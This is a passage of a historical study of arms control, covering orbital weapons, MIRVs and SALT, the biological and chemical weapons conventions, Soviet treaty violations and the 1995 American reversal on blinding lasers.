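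Cameron's explanation fits the timing better. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two powers wanted to settle their dispute over Germany, and Moscow feared a West German bomb most. A ban on atmospheric tests would make it much harder for a country without nuclear weapons to develop them. West Germany signed the treaty, but the ban did less to restrain the states that already had arsenals or were closest to building them. France and China refused to join, and China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964.

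Public fear of fallout also pushed both governments towards a ban. The treaty addressed that fear while letting both governments keep developing new weapons, so a leading power could accept it without giving up much.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 required even less of the two powers. Under Article IV they promise not "to place in orbit around the earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. They also promise not to put such weapons on the moon or other celestial bodies, or to station them in space in any other way. The article allows only peaceful use of these bodies and forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there.

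These stricter rules do not cover the space between the earth and the moon. Article IV does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, or satellites used for spying, guiding missiles or carrying military messages. It also does not affect ordinary long-range missiles, whose warheads travel through space for most of the flight but fall back to earth without going into orbit. The treaty lets parties visit each other's installations on the moon, but it gives them no right to inspect satellites.

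In November 1967, less than a month after the Outer Space Treaty took effect, McNamara announced that Soviet forces appeared to be developing a missile that would send a warhead into a low orbit and bring it down before it had circled the earth once. The weapon could approach the United States from the south, while most American warning radars faced north. McNamara said it did not violate the treaty, because it would not complete an orbit and there was no sign that the test flights had carried nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union deployed a small number of these missiles from 1969 and retired them in the early 1980s.

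Neither power gave up much by promising not to keep bombs in orbit. A satellite in low orbit circles the earth in about ninety minutes, but the earth turns underneath it, so it comes within reach of a particular target only at certain times. A government that wanted to be able to hit Moscow or Washington at any moment would need many bombs in orbit. A missile in a silo could reach its target in about half an hour. It was also cheaper and more accurate, and technicians could repair it. A bomb in orbit was exposed to attack, and a fault might bring it down in the wrong place.

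American officials had reached this view before there was a treaty. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, said publicly that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. A year later Gromyko proposed a ban, and in October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on all states to refrain from orbiting such weapons. The United States supported the resolution even though it didn't provide for inspections, because it expected its tracking stations to detect launches and objects in orbit. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none in April 1967.

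The simplest explanation is enough here. Both powers gave up a weapon they did not need and kept the satellites and missiles they did need. The treaty was still useful because it removed the worry that the other side might try orbital bombs anyway and force a costly response. But the case provides little evidence about whether a leader will give up something it values.

### Why several warheads favour the side that fires first

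A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) is one of several warheads on a single missile, each of which can hit a different target. After the main rockets burn out, a small powered stage turns and changes speed between releases to put each warhead on its own path. Earlier missiles with several warheads scattered them around one target.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and any warhead aimed at a silo has an 80% chance of destroying it. If every missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all 1,000 will destroy about 800 of its rival's missiles. It will then have none left while its rival has about 200, so firing first puts it at a disadvantage.

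If every missile instead carries three warheads, the attacker can fire 667 missiles and aim two warheads at each silo. Each silo has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of surviving both, so the rival is left with about 40 missiles carrying 120 warheads. The attacker still has 333 missiles with 999 warheads. Each country can see that the other could do this, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire before it loses its own missiles.

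The example leaves out submarines and bombers, which an attack on silos would mostly miss, and its 80% figure is too high for the warheads of 1970. MIRVs became more dangerous to silos as they became more accurate. But the example shows why critics wanted to stop MIRVs before either side had many of them.

### American MIRVs and the SALT accords

American planners had other reasons for building MIRVs. They expected the Soviet Union to expand its missile defences, and many warheads arriving together could overwhelm those defences. MIRVs also let the United States attack more targets without building more missiles. The two missiles designed to carry them, the land-based Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon, both made their first test flights on 16 August 1968.

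Five days later President Johnson was due to announce the start of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. On the night of 20 August Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and he cancelled the announcement. The talks did not begin until November 1969, under President Nixon. By then the American MIRV programme was well advanced. The first Minuteman III missiles, each carrying three warheads, were in service in June 1970, and the first submarine with Poseidon missiles went on patrol in March 1971.

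The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT accords in Moscow on 26 May 1972. These were the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers against a little over 1,050 for the United States, and up to 950 submarine launchers against 710. It did not limit the number of warheads each missile could carry.

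The Nixon administration defended these unequal numbers by pointing to warheads. Cameron reports that the administration expected to have about 3,200 MIRVs when the agreement expired in 1977. Laird told Nixon privately that the United States could stay ahead because it had "the technological capability that far outstrips the Soviet Union". Maurer takes this as strong support for his thesis, and he is right about what American officials hoped for in 1972. The agreement capped launchers, which the Soviet Union was building quickly, but not warheads, where Washington expected to stay ahead.

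Political pressure also shaped the plan. Congress was reluctant to pay for new weapons during the Vietnam War, and Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the accords. Cameron argues that new weapons also won support for the treaties at home and reassured allies that American protection was still credible. A government under those pressures may find it hard to give up a promising weapon even if it doubts the weapon's military value.

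Verification pushed the agreement in the same direction. The Soviet Union had long refused to let foreign inspectors in. According to CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, the arms agreements of the 1970s became possible once the two sides relied on satellites and other outside monitoring instead. Satellite images can show how many silos a country has, but not how many warheads are inside each missile.

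### Whether a ban on MIRVs was ever available

A ban on MIRV tests could have stopped deployment without anyone looking inside a silo. A MIRV missile releases several warheads on separate paths high above the earth, where radars and ships can track them, and a state would hardly trust a complicated new system that it had never flown. Officials in the American arms control agency favoured a test ban, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both sides to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons.

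The two governments exchanged proposals that spring. The United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, and it demanded on-site inspection. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment, but not testing. Each proposal favored the side that made it. The American one would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing MIRVs, which it had not yet done, while the United States kept a design it had already tested. The Soviet one would have let Soviet engineers catch up in testing while the United States could not deploy its own MIRVs. Washington also had good reason to expect that Moscow would refuse inspectors.

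A ban would have been easiest before August 1968, when neither side had flown a MIRV. But the arms talks had not started, and Johnson's planned proposals for them did not include a limit on MIRVs. Every American test from that month on made a ban less attractive to the Soviet Union. Nixon never offered a test ban without inspectors, so he gave up the chance to find out whether Soviet leaders would accept one. There is little evidence that they pressed for a ban at any stage, so it would be too strong to say that he lost an agreement he could have had.

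The American lead in MIRVs was short. In August 1973 the United States announced that the Soviet Union had tested them, and by 1975 Soviet forces were deploying them. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more or heavier warheads, so the launcher numbers that had looked harmless in 1972 now favoured Moscow. By the end of the decade American planners feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most American land-based missiles.

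Kissinger, who had overseen the talks, acknowledged the mistake at a press briefing in December 1974, saying he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. He was less apologetic in his memoirs, where he argued that giving up MIRVs and missile defences together would have left the Soviet Union with the advantage.

The United States later spent years trying to reduce the large Soviet missiles. The START I treaty of 1991 required the Soviet Union to scrap half of its heaviest ones and, as Maurer points out, required no similar cut from the United States, which had no missiles that heavy. In January 1993 the two countries agreed in a second treaty, START II, to give up all land-based missiles with multiple warheads. START II never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, a day after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile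 Treaty.

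## Biological and chemical weapons, 1969 to 2026

On 25 November 1969, eight days after the SALT talks opened, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops. It would destroy its stocks and not use such weapons even in response to a biological attack. He asked for nothing in return. His administration kept testing MIRVs and kept its nerve gas, so a general preference for restraint can't explain the decision.

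The US biological weapons programme had finally reached fruition after 25 years of work when Nixon ended it, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stock of these weapons and kept only research on defences.

### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The review began with the Defense Department. *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the State Department's guide to the declassified papers, opens with Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's request for an immediate study of both kinds of weapon. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in March 1968 nerve agent from an army test in Utah had killed about 6,000 sheep.

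National Security Council staff summarised the arguments that October. Biological agents were cheap, and a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could predict their effects or confine them to a target. They also took days to make anyone ill. A country might not know who had attacked it, and a reply in kind would come too late to matter. In an all-out nuclear war, germs would probably add little to the destruction. Agents that sickened people without killing them seemed useful only against an unprepared "third world" enemy that could not escalate. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping a full arsenal, and the Defense Department recommended research for defence only. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

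Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government's arms control agency, thought the low cost of biological weapons was the best reason for the United States to stop making them. The country could afford nuclear weapons and most others could not, so it had every interest in keeping mass destruction expensive. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalled visiting Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre, in 1963, where an officer told him that the army made anthrax spores because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, the published version of his Senate testimony of April 1969, Meselson called a germ attack on a nuclear power "absolutely lunatic", because the victim could launch its missiles before most people fell ill. But he added that such weapons held certain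 advantages for poor and small countries without nuclear weapons. He wrote papers along these lines for Henry Kissinger, a friend from Harvard.

It is hard to tell how much this argument influenced the decision. The council's staff noted that almost any industrial nation could make biological agents, but they argued for giving them up because the weapons had little military value and keeping them would do political damage. Meselson was recalling his own part more than fifty years later, and he may have overrated it. The two arguments also support each other, because a nuclear power should want nobody to have a weapon that adds little to its own arsenal but a great deal to a weak state's forces. Fear of spread probably supported a choice that the weapons' low military value had already made easy.

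The government then had to decide about toxins, which are poisons made by living things, though chemists can synthesize some of them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins however they were produced, while Kissinger suggested giving up only those that came from organisms. In February 1970 Nixon renounced them all. Meselson had written a paper urging this, and by his account Kissinger told him that only its section on the president's authority and credibility had mattered to Nixon. The Joint Chiefs saw no immediate practical use for toxins, so Nixon gave up very little to avoid looking inconsistent.

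Chemical weapons went through the same review with a different result. Nixon's formal decision, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept them to deter a chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. The council's staff had concluded that Soviet chemical forces in Europe surpassed the American ones, and American commanders could imagine a war there in which both sides used gas but not nuclear weapons. The officials and the public pressure were the same for both kinds of weapon, but officers could describe a use only for gas.

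### A convention without inspectors

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in August 1969. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty to cover chemical weapons too, but the United States opposed combining them. The Soviet Union accepted separate treaties in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It took effect in March 1975.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose, or to make equipment for delivering them in war. The rule depends on purpose because a laboratory needs live anthrax to develop a vaccine against it, but the convention provides no inspectors to check that purpose. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet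 Union could veto any action. Bernard Baruch had refused to accept such a veto in the control of atomic weapons in 1946.

American officials could accept a ban on biological weapons without inspections in 1972 because the United States had already given up the weapons and they thought a country that cheated would gain little. Inspection would also have been very difficult. The tanks used to grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for bombs, and a government expecting inspectors can clean the tanks before they arrive.

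### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union decided to expand its biological weapons programme sometime between 1969 and 1971, as the United States was closing its own. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reconstructs the decision from interviews with scientists who worked on the civilian side. None of them had access to the highest-level discussions, and the documents remain secret, so its account of motives is partly inference.

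The Soviet programme dated from 1928, and by the late 1960s it was stagnating. One of its scientists, Igor Domaradskij, said it produced so little that the military considered closing it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, much as their American counterparts did. Soviet biology had also suffered for decades under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics.

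Yuri Ovchinnikov and Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov changed the outcome. Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, saw that Western scientists were learning to move genes between organisms and that Soviet science was far behind. He apparently concluded that the leadership would pay to catch up only if he offered it a weapon. Smirnov had run the military programme since the 1950s and wanted it to continue. A secret order of 1971 created Biopreparat, which worked on weapons under civilian cover. The Soviet government was already building the weapons the convention prohibited when it signed the next year.

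Nixon's renunciation did not reassure Moscow. In August 1972 four Soviet officials toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and their leader, the health minister Boris Petrovsky, complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas thinks the intelligence chiefs must have known that the United States had closed its programme. But military intelligence often exaggerated foreign threats to win money for new weapons, and officials lower down had no way to check. An American offer of more extensive inspections might have helped the sceptics in the Soviet military, but it would not have removed Ovchinnikov's reason for wanting the programme.

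By the 1980s the Soviet biological weapons programme was by far the largest in the world. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, which worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and Biopreparat. Scientists tried to make plague bacteria that resisted antibiotics and smallpox strains deadlier than the natural one. A programme called Ekology developed diseases for use against livestock and crops. Some scientists believed the weapons were meant for American survivors of a nuclear war, and others thought the main target was China.

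The first strong sign of cheating came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence services suspected the truth but could not prove it without a right of inspection. Proof came from people who had worked inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes (University of Maryland, 2013), defected to the West in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he described an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the convention and ordered it to stop. Officials under Vladimir Putin have since denied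 that it was ever offensive, and outsiders still cannot enter the military institutes. Most public information concerns Biopreparat. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes the Defense Ministry's part of the programme as larger, more important and still unknown.

This is the clearest case in the record of a leader giving up a weapon and a follower using the opportunity to overtake it. The cheating lasted about twenty years, and for most of that time the United States did not know its extent. In a war, that mistake might have been catastrophic. But the treaty did not cause the Soviet programme, which grew out of Soviet science and military politics, and an American arsenal would have given Smirnov one more argument for expanding it. When Washington learned the scale of the cheating in the 1990s, it stayed in the convention and did not rebuild its own arsenal, which suggests that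 American officials still saw little use for biological weapons when they had nuclear ones.

The discovery led to an attempt to add inspections. Negotiators worked on a verification protocol from 1995, but in July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, although it had been the victim of the largest known violation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the rejection to concern about companies' secrets. American officials also worried about exposing their defensive research and doubted that the proposed visits would catch a determined cheat. Meselson, who served on an American delegation to the talks, blames a drug industry association that assumed its members would object. After the talks had collapsed, he asked Roy Vagelos, the chief executive of Merck, who said the company would have welcomed verification because its valuable secrets were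 in its research laboratories, not its factories. Coe and Vaynman's argument about the drawbacks of inspection may help to explain the rejection, although Vagelos's answer suggests that the government overestimated those drawbacks.

### Chemical weapons from Nixon to Bush

Nixon's 1969 decision reaffirmed that the United States would not use lethal gas first and extended that promise to incapacitating chemicals. It left out tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. In 1970 he sent the 1925 Geneva Protocol back to the Senate, stating that it covered neither. The Foreign Relations Committee rejected that reading, and ratification stalled until President Gerald Ford offered a compromise in late 1974. He renounced the first use of tear gas and herbicides in war, with exceptions such as clearing plants around bases and using tear gas to rescue crews behind enemy lines.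 The Senate then approved the Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention together. Ford ratified both in January 1975, almost fifty years after American delegates had signed the Protocol. A reservation to the Protocol allowed the United States to retaliate with gas if an enemy used it first.

By then the army had stopped making chemical weapons. In 1969 it held about 30,000 tons of chemical agent, including some 13,000 tons of mustard gas that the Defense Department wanted to destroy. The department advised against further production until it had binary weapons. A binary shell carries two less dangerous chemicals in separate containers, and they mix to form nerve agent after the gun fires. Such shells are safer to store and move, which mattered to allies who didn't want nerve gas on their territory.

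Congress refused for years to pay for new binary chemical shells. Ronald Reagan's administration argued that the Soviet Union had a large and modern stock of chemical weapons and would not bargain seriously until the United States began to replace its own ageing one. In 1983 Vice President George Bush cast tie-breaking votes in the Senate in favour of the shells, but the House of Representatives blocked the money. In 1985 Congress agreed to fund them on condition that the army destroy its older weapons. Production began in December 1987, ending an eighteen-year halt in American chemical weapons production.

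In April 1984 Bush also presented the administration's draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which would have banned the possession of chemical weapons everywhere. Inspectors could have visited any military or government-owned site at short notice, and the host country could not have refused. The Soviet Union called this a licence for spying. Some critics suspected that the administration had made the demand because it expected a refusal, and later events give them some support. After the Soviet Union, under Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted mandatory inspections in August 1987, American agencies began to worry about foreigners inspecting their secret sites. By 1991 the United States was asking for the right to limit what inspectors could see.

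Gorbachev's wider change of policy explains the Soviet concession better than the new binary shells do, though the shells may have helped a little. The concession came four months before production of the shells started, but Congress had already voted the money, so Soviet officials could expect it. Gorbachev was also accepting intrusive inspection in other negotiations, including the talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, where binary shells played no part.

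On 1 June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a bilateral agreement to stop making chemical weapons and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each, with inspections to verify compliance. The agreement never took effect, but the United States stopped producing binary chemical weapons that year. It still wanted to keep about 2% of its stock until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined a worldwide ban. Other governments objected that this would divide the ban's members into those with chemical weapons and those without.

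Bush, now president, dropped the demand on 13 May 1991. He promised that once a treaty took effect the United States would not use chemical weapons for any reason, even in retaliation, and would destroy its entire stock. The Gulf War had ended ten weeks earlier. American troops had fought in protective suits against Iraq, which had used gas on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and had won without needing gas. Because the United States had the strongest conventional forces, chemical weapons were mainly a way for weaker opponents to hurt it. The decision fits the fear-of-spread explanation better than Nixon's does, because Bush gave up a stock his armed forces had wanted to keep, and did so to get other countries to join the treaty. But the stock was old, and a 1985 law already required the army to destroy most of it.

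### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris in January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. Members may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy those they have. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, including newly invented compounds. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the inspections.

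Each member starts by declaring its weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. The convention sorts these chemicals into three schedules by their danger and ordinary uses. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents and mustard gas, and a member may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which can be used to make inks or mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

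Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find. They watch the destruction of weapons continuously and visit civilian plants with 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 plants and five days' for Schedule 3. There they mainly need to establish that the plant makes what its owner declared and no Schedule 1 chemicals. They can do much of this by reading records, looking at pipework and taking samples, without learning the details of a commercial process. Chemical companies helped develop these procedures. Meselson recalls that Monsanto and DuPont each released a specialist from normal duties to assist the negotiators.

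A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors can set out with 12 hours' notice and that the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. But the accused state can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them inside the perimeter. It may then cover equipment, shut down computers and negotiate which rooms they see, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to satisfy them in other ways. This is much less access than Bush's draft proposed in 1984. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because one that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

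The convention also makes it costly to stay out. Members may not sell Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members and, since April 2000, may not trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with them. Before exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member, they must obtain a written assurance about the end use. A non-member with a large chemical industry would therefore lose customers.

### The Senate fight of 1997

If the Senate did not approve the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of April 1997, American firms would face its trade penalties even though the United States had signed in 1993, and no American would sit on the first Executive Council. The industry's trade association estimated that up to $600 million in sales a year was at risk. Chemical companies had campaigned against the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, but by the 1990s they made very little for the army and a great deal for export. Meselson adds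 that they wanted a better public image after years of criticism over pollution.

President Bill Clinton's administration had already failed once to get the Chemical Weapons Convention through the Senate. In September 1996 it asked the Senate to withdraw the treaty on the day of a planned vote, as Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, reminded his colleagues in the Congressional Record. Helms led the opponents again the following spring. They argued that inspectors could not catch small-scale production, and that the states they feared most, such as Libya, Iraq and North Korea, would stay out or cheat. They thought foreign inspectors would intrude on American businesses and carry off their secrets. They also warned that the convention's promises of assistance and open trade in chemicals would help hostile members build weapons. In *Six Faulty Reasons for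 Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), published the day before the vote, Thomas Moore of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the administration of putting "immense pressure" on Senate leaders.

Supporters replied that the United States was going to destroy its weapons anyway, so it might as well get other countries to do the same. Opponents agreed that the weapons would be destroyed, and one told the Senate that they would disappear "with or without" the convention, according to the Congressional Record. The Senate fight is therefore a weak test of whether a leader will give up something it values, because Congress had decided to destroy the weapons twelve years earlier. Senators were arguing about inspections at home and trust in other governments.

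Negotiators from both parties, working with the Republican majority leader Trent Lott, drew up 33 conditions and agreed on 28 of them. The other five would have made ratification wait for Russia or for hostile states to join, barred inspectors from certain countries, required a very high standard of detection, or demanded changes to the articles on assistance and trade. The Senate struck all five, any of which could have kept the United States out. It approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997) noted that the vote came five days before the treaty took effect. All 45 Democrats voted in favour, while the Republicans split 29 to 26.

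In his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to carry out the 28 conditions. Some were harmless, but others weakened the system that American negotiators had helped to design. One prevented inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States, and another required a search warrant if an owner refused a challenge inspection. A third preserved Ford's exceptions for tear gas, although the convention forbids its use as a method of warfare. A 1998 law also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, which the convention does not allow. The United States thus shaped the limits after the negotiations had finished, when other governments could no longer object to the text. India followed with a similar restriction on samples. The United States was also slow to declare its civilian plants, and inspectors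 did not begin visiting them until 2000.

### Destruction and violations

The convention gave members ten years to destroy their weapons, with a possible extension to April 2012. The United States missed both deadlines. People living near the storage sites objected to burning nerve gas, and the army had to develop other methods in Colorado and Kentucky. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its declared stock of about 40,000 tonnes. Workers at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky destroyed the last American chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023. The OPCW had then verified the destruction of every chemical weapon that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes in all.

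Undeclared chemical weapons were also a problem. In March 2018 someone smeared a nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in the English city of Salisbury. He survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling the discarded bottle that had held the agent. It was a Novichok, one of a family of agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret while their government was negotiating the ban. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2019 the treaty's members, with Russian support, responded by adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1. In 2020 laboratories found a similar agent in the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. No member asked for a challenge inspection in Russia. A few grams of poison would be easy to move in the days before inspectors could enter.

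Russia has also used gas in its war against Ukraine. In May 2024 the US State Department concluded that Russian troops had fired chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their positions. OPCW laboratories have found tear gas in samples from the front. Russia denies breaking the convention. In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council, losing its seat for the first time.

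Syria cheated on a larger scale. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after its forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. Inspectors supervised the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But the government had concealed part of its programme, and OPCW investigators later held its air force responsible for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Russia had used its veto in 2017 to end an earlier UN investigation into who was responsible. In 2021 the convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. For years inspectors found discrepancies in Syria's declaration but could not force the government to explain them. That changed only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited the OPCW to examine the sites he had hidden.

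In 2026 the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt and North Korea have never signed. None of the violations has led the United States to rebuild its stock. The follower's violations have been useful for assassinations and for clearing trenches, but they have not produced an advantage that would make the United States regret giving up its chemical weapons.

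The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. The State Department has assessed in recent years that Russia and North Korea maintain offensive programmes, and the convention gives other members no way to establish whether this is true. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with a verification system based on AI. The United States had rejected the last plan for checking compliance in 2001.

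## Blinding lasers, 1973 to 2026

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, before any army had fielded one (Arkin, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, 1995), whereas the bans on biological and chemical weapons required states to destroy weapons they already had. Armies were already using lasers to measure distances to targets and guide bombs, but a beam of the same kind can ruin an eye in a fraction of a second. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a small point on the retina, its light-sensitive layer, making the beam about 100,000 times more intense. Binoculars gather more light and make the injury worse. Doctors cannot repair the damage. Goggles can block one known wavelength, but a weapon can fire several.

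### Red Cross experts and American lasers

Government experts discussed anti-personnel lasers at conferences in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976, and some of them thought the weapon was a long way off. American companies were already working on it. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, dates the first American contracts, for lasers mounted on attack helicopters, to 1975 and 1976.

Sweden tried again in 1986, when it and Switzerland offered a resolution at the international Red Cross conference suggesting that the laws of war might already forbid the use of lasers against people. A few states with an interest in the weapon objected, and most others thought it was science fiction, according to Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), took part in much of what followed. The conference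 only asked governments to take care when they developed new weapons. Sweden raised the subject at the United Nations in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991. States that opposed any rules argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him, so the third meeting compared blindness with other war injuries. About half of the soldiers wounded in modern wars return to duty within fifty days, but blinded soldiers never do. Peters adds that conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, so most victims of a laser would have survived an ordinary wound. The experts also doubted that anyone could build a laser that only dazzled, because a beam that dazzles at long range will blind someone standing closer. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether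 existing law banned deliberate blinding, but most of them favoured adding a protocol on lasers to the CCW.

The US Army's lawyers concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful, and more humane than the injuries that comparable weapons cause. By 1995 the United States had at least ten programmes for laser weapons that could blind (Human Rights Watch, *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons*, 1995).

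The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, or LCMS, a battery-powered laser fixed to an M-16 rifle. The whole system weighed 42 pounds. A soldier would use it to find and disrupt enemy gun sights, binoculars and night-vision devices. It could overload electronic sensors, but binoculars have none, so the beam would pass through the glass into the user's eye. In a 1994 legal review, the Army acknowledged that the laser might cause permanent blindness at ranges up to 1,000 metres. The Army wanted about 2,500 of them.

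It is harder to say who led in blinding lasers than in atomic bombs or MIRVs. Britain put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it. According to a US intelligence report of July 1996, obtained by Human Rights Watch, Russia led the world in developing blinding lasers. But if leading means having a usable weapon ready to make or sell, the known leaders in 1995 were the United States and China.

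### The reversal of 1995

In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly to tighten its rules on landmines. Sweden pressed other governments to leave room for a new protocol. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers and only the United States opposed one. Michael Matheson, the State Department lawyer who spoke for the American delegation, said that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits". The review conference would probably require consensus, which would allow the United States to block a protocol alone.

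In February President Clinton wrote to members of Congress that talks on lasers would distract governments from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing, because those members were among the leading campaigners against landmines.

That spring the Chinese state company Norinco offered a laser called the ZM-87 at an arms fair in the Philippines. It weighed about 73 pounds with its tripod. Its sales leaflet said one of its main uses was "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, and its specifications claimed it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres.

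Human Rights Watch published its report on the American programmes in May. According to Doswald-Beck, the report, the press coverage and further approaches from the ICRC prompted a high-level Pentagon review. The military also had doubts. Marines had taken experimental lasers to Somalia early that year, but their commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, forbade them to use the lasers to dazzle people. The Army nevertheless decided in June to buy its first LCMS weapons. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress urged Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding.

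The Army signed a production contract on 31 August. The next day Perry announced that the Defense Department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support talks on a ban. "Unenhanced vision" meant seeing without binoculars or a gun sight. Human Rights Watch suspected that officials had chosen the wording to save the LCMS, whose stated purpose was to attack optical equipment.

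The Army seems to have read the policy that way too. In a statement carried by the Roanoke Times, it said that Perry's policy did not affect its production plans. Two weeks later, on 5 October, Deputy Defense Secretary John White ordered the Army to stop the programme, and it complied "reluctantly", according to the Roanoke Times' *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995). A Pentagon spokesman said White had decided the LCMS "did not fit in under the proscription against blinding lasers", which could mean either that the weapon broke the new policy or that the policy didn't cover it. Either way, the cancellation went further than the treaty would require, because the final text leaves room for lasers aimed at optical equipment.

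### What the Army gave up

Accounts of the LCMS's cost differ, mostly because they count different things. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reported that the Army had spent $23 million and was due to spend another $17 million. The first figure is close to the $22 million that Human Rights Watch had reported in May. The second is almost certainly the 31 August contract, which Human Rights Watch and Peters put at $16.8 million for 50 weapons and 25 low-powered training versions.

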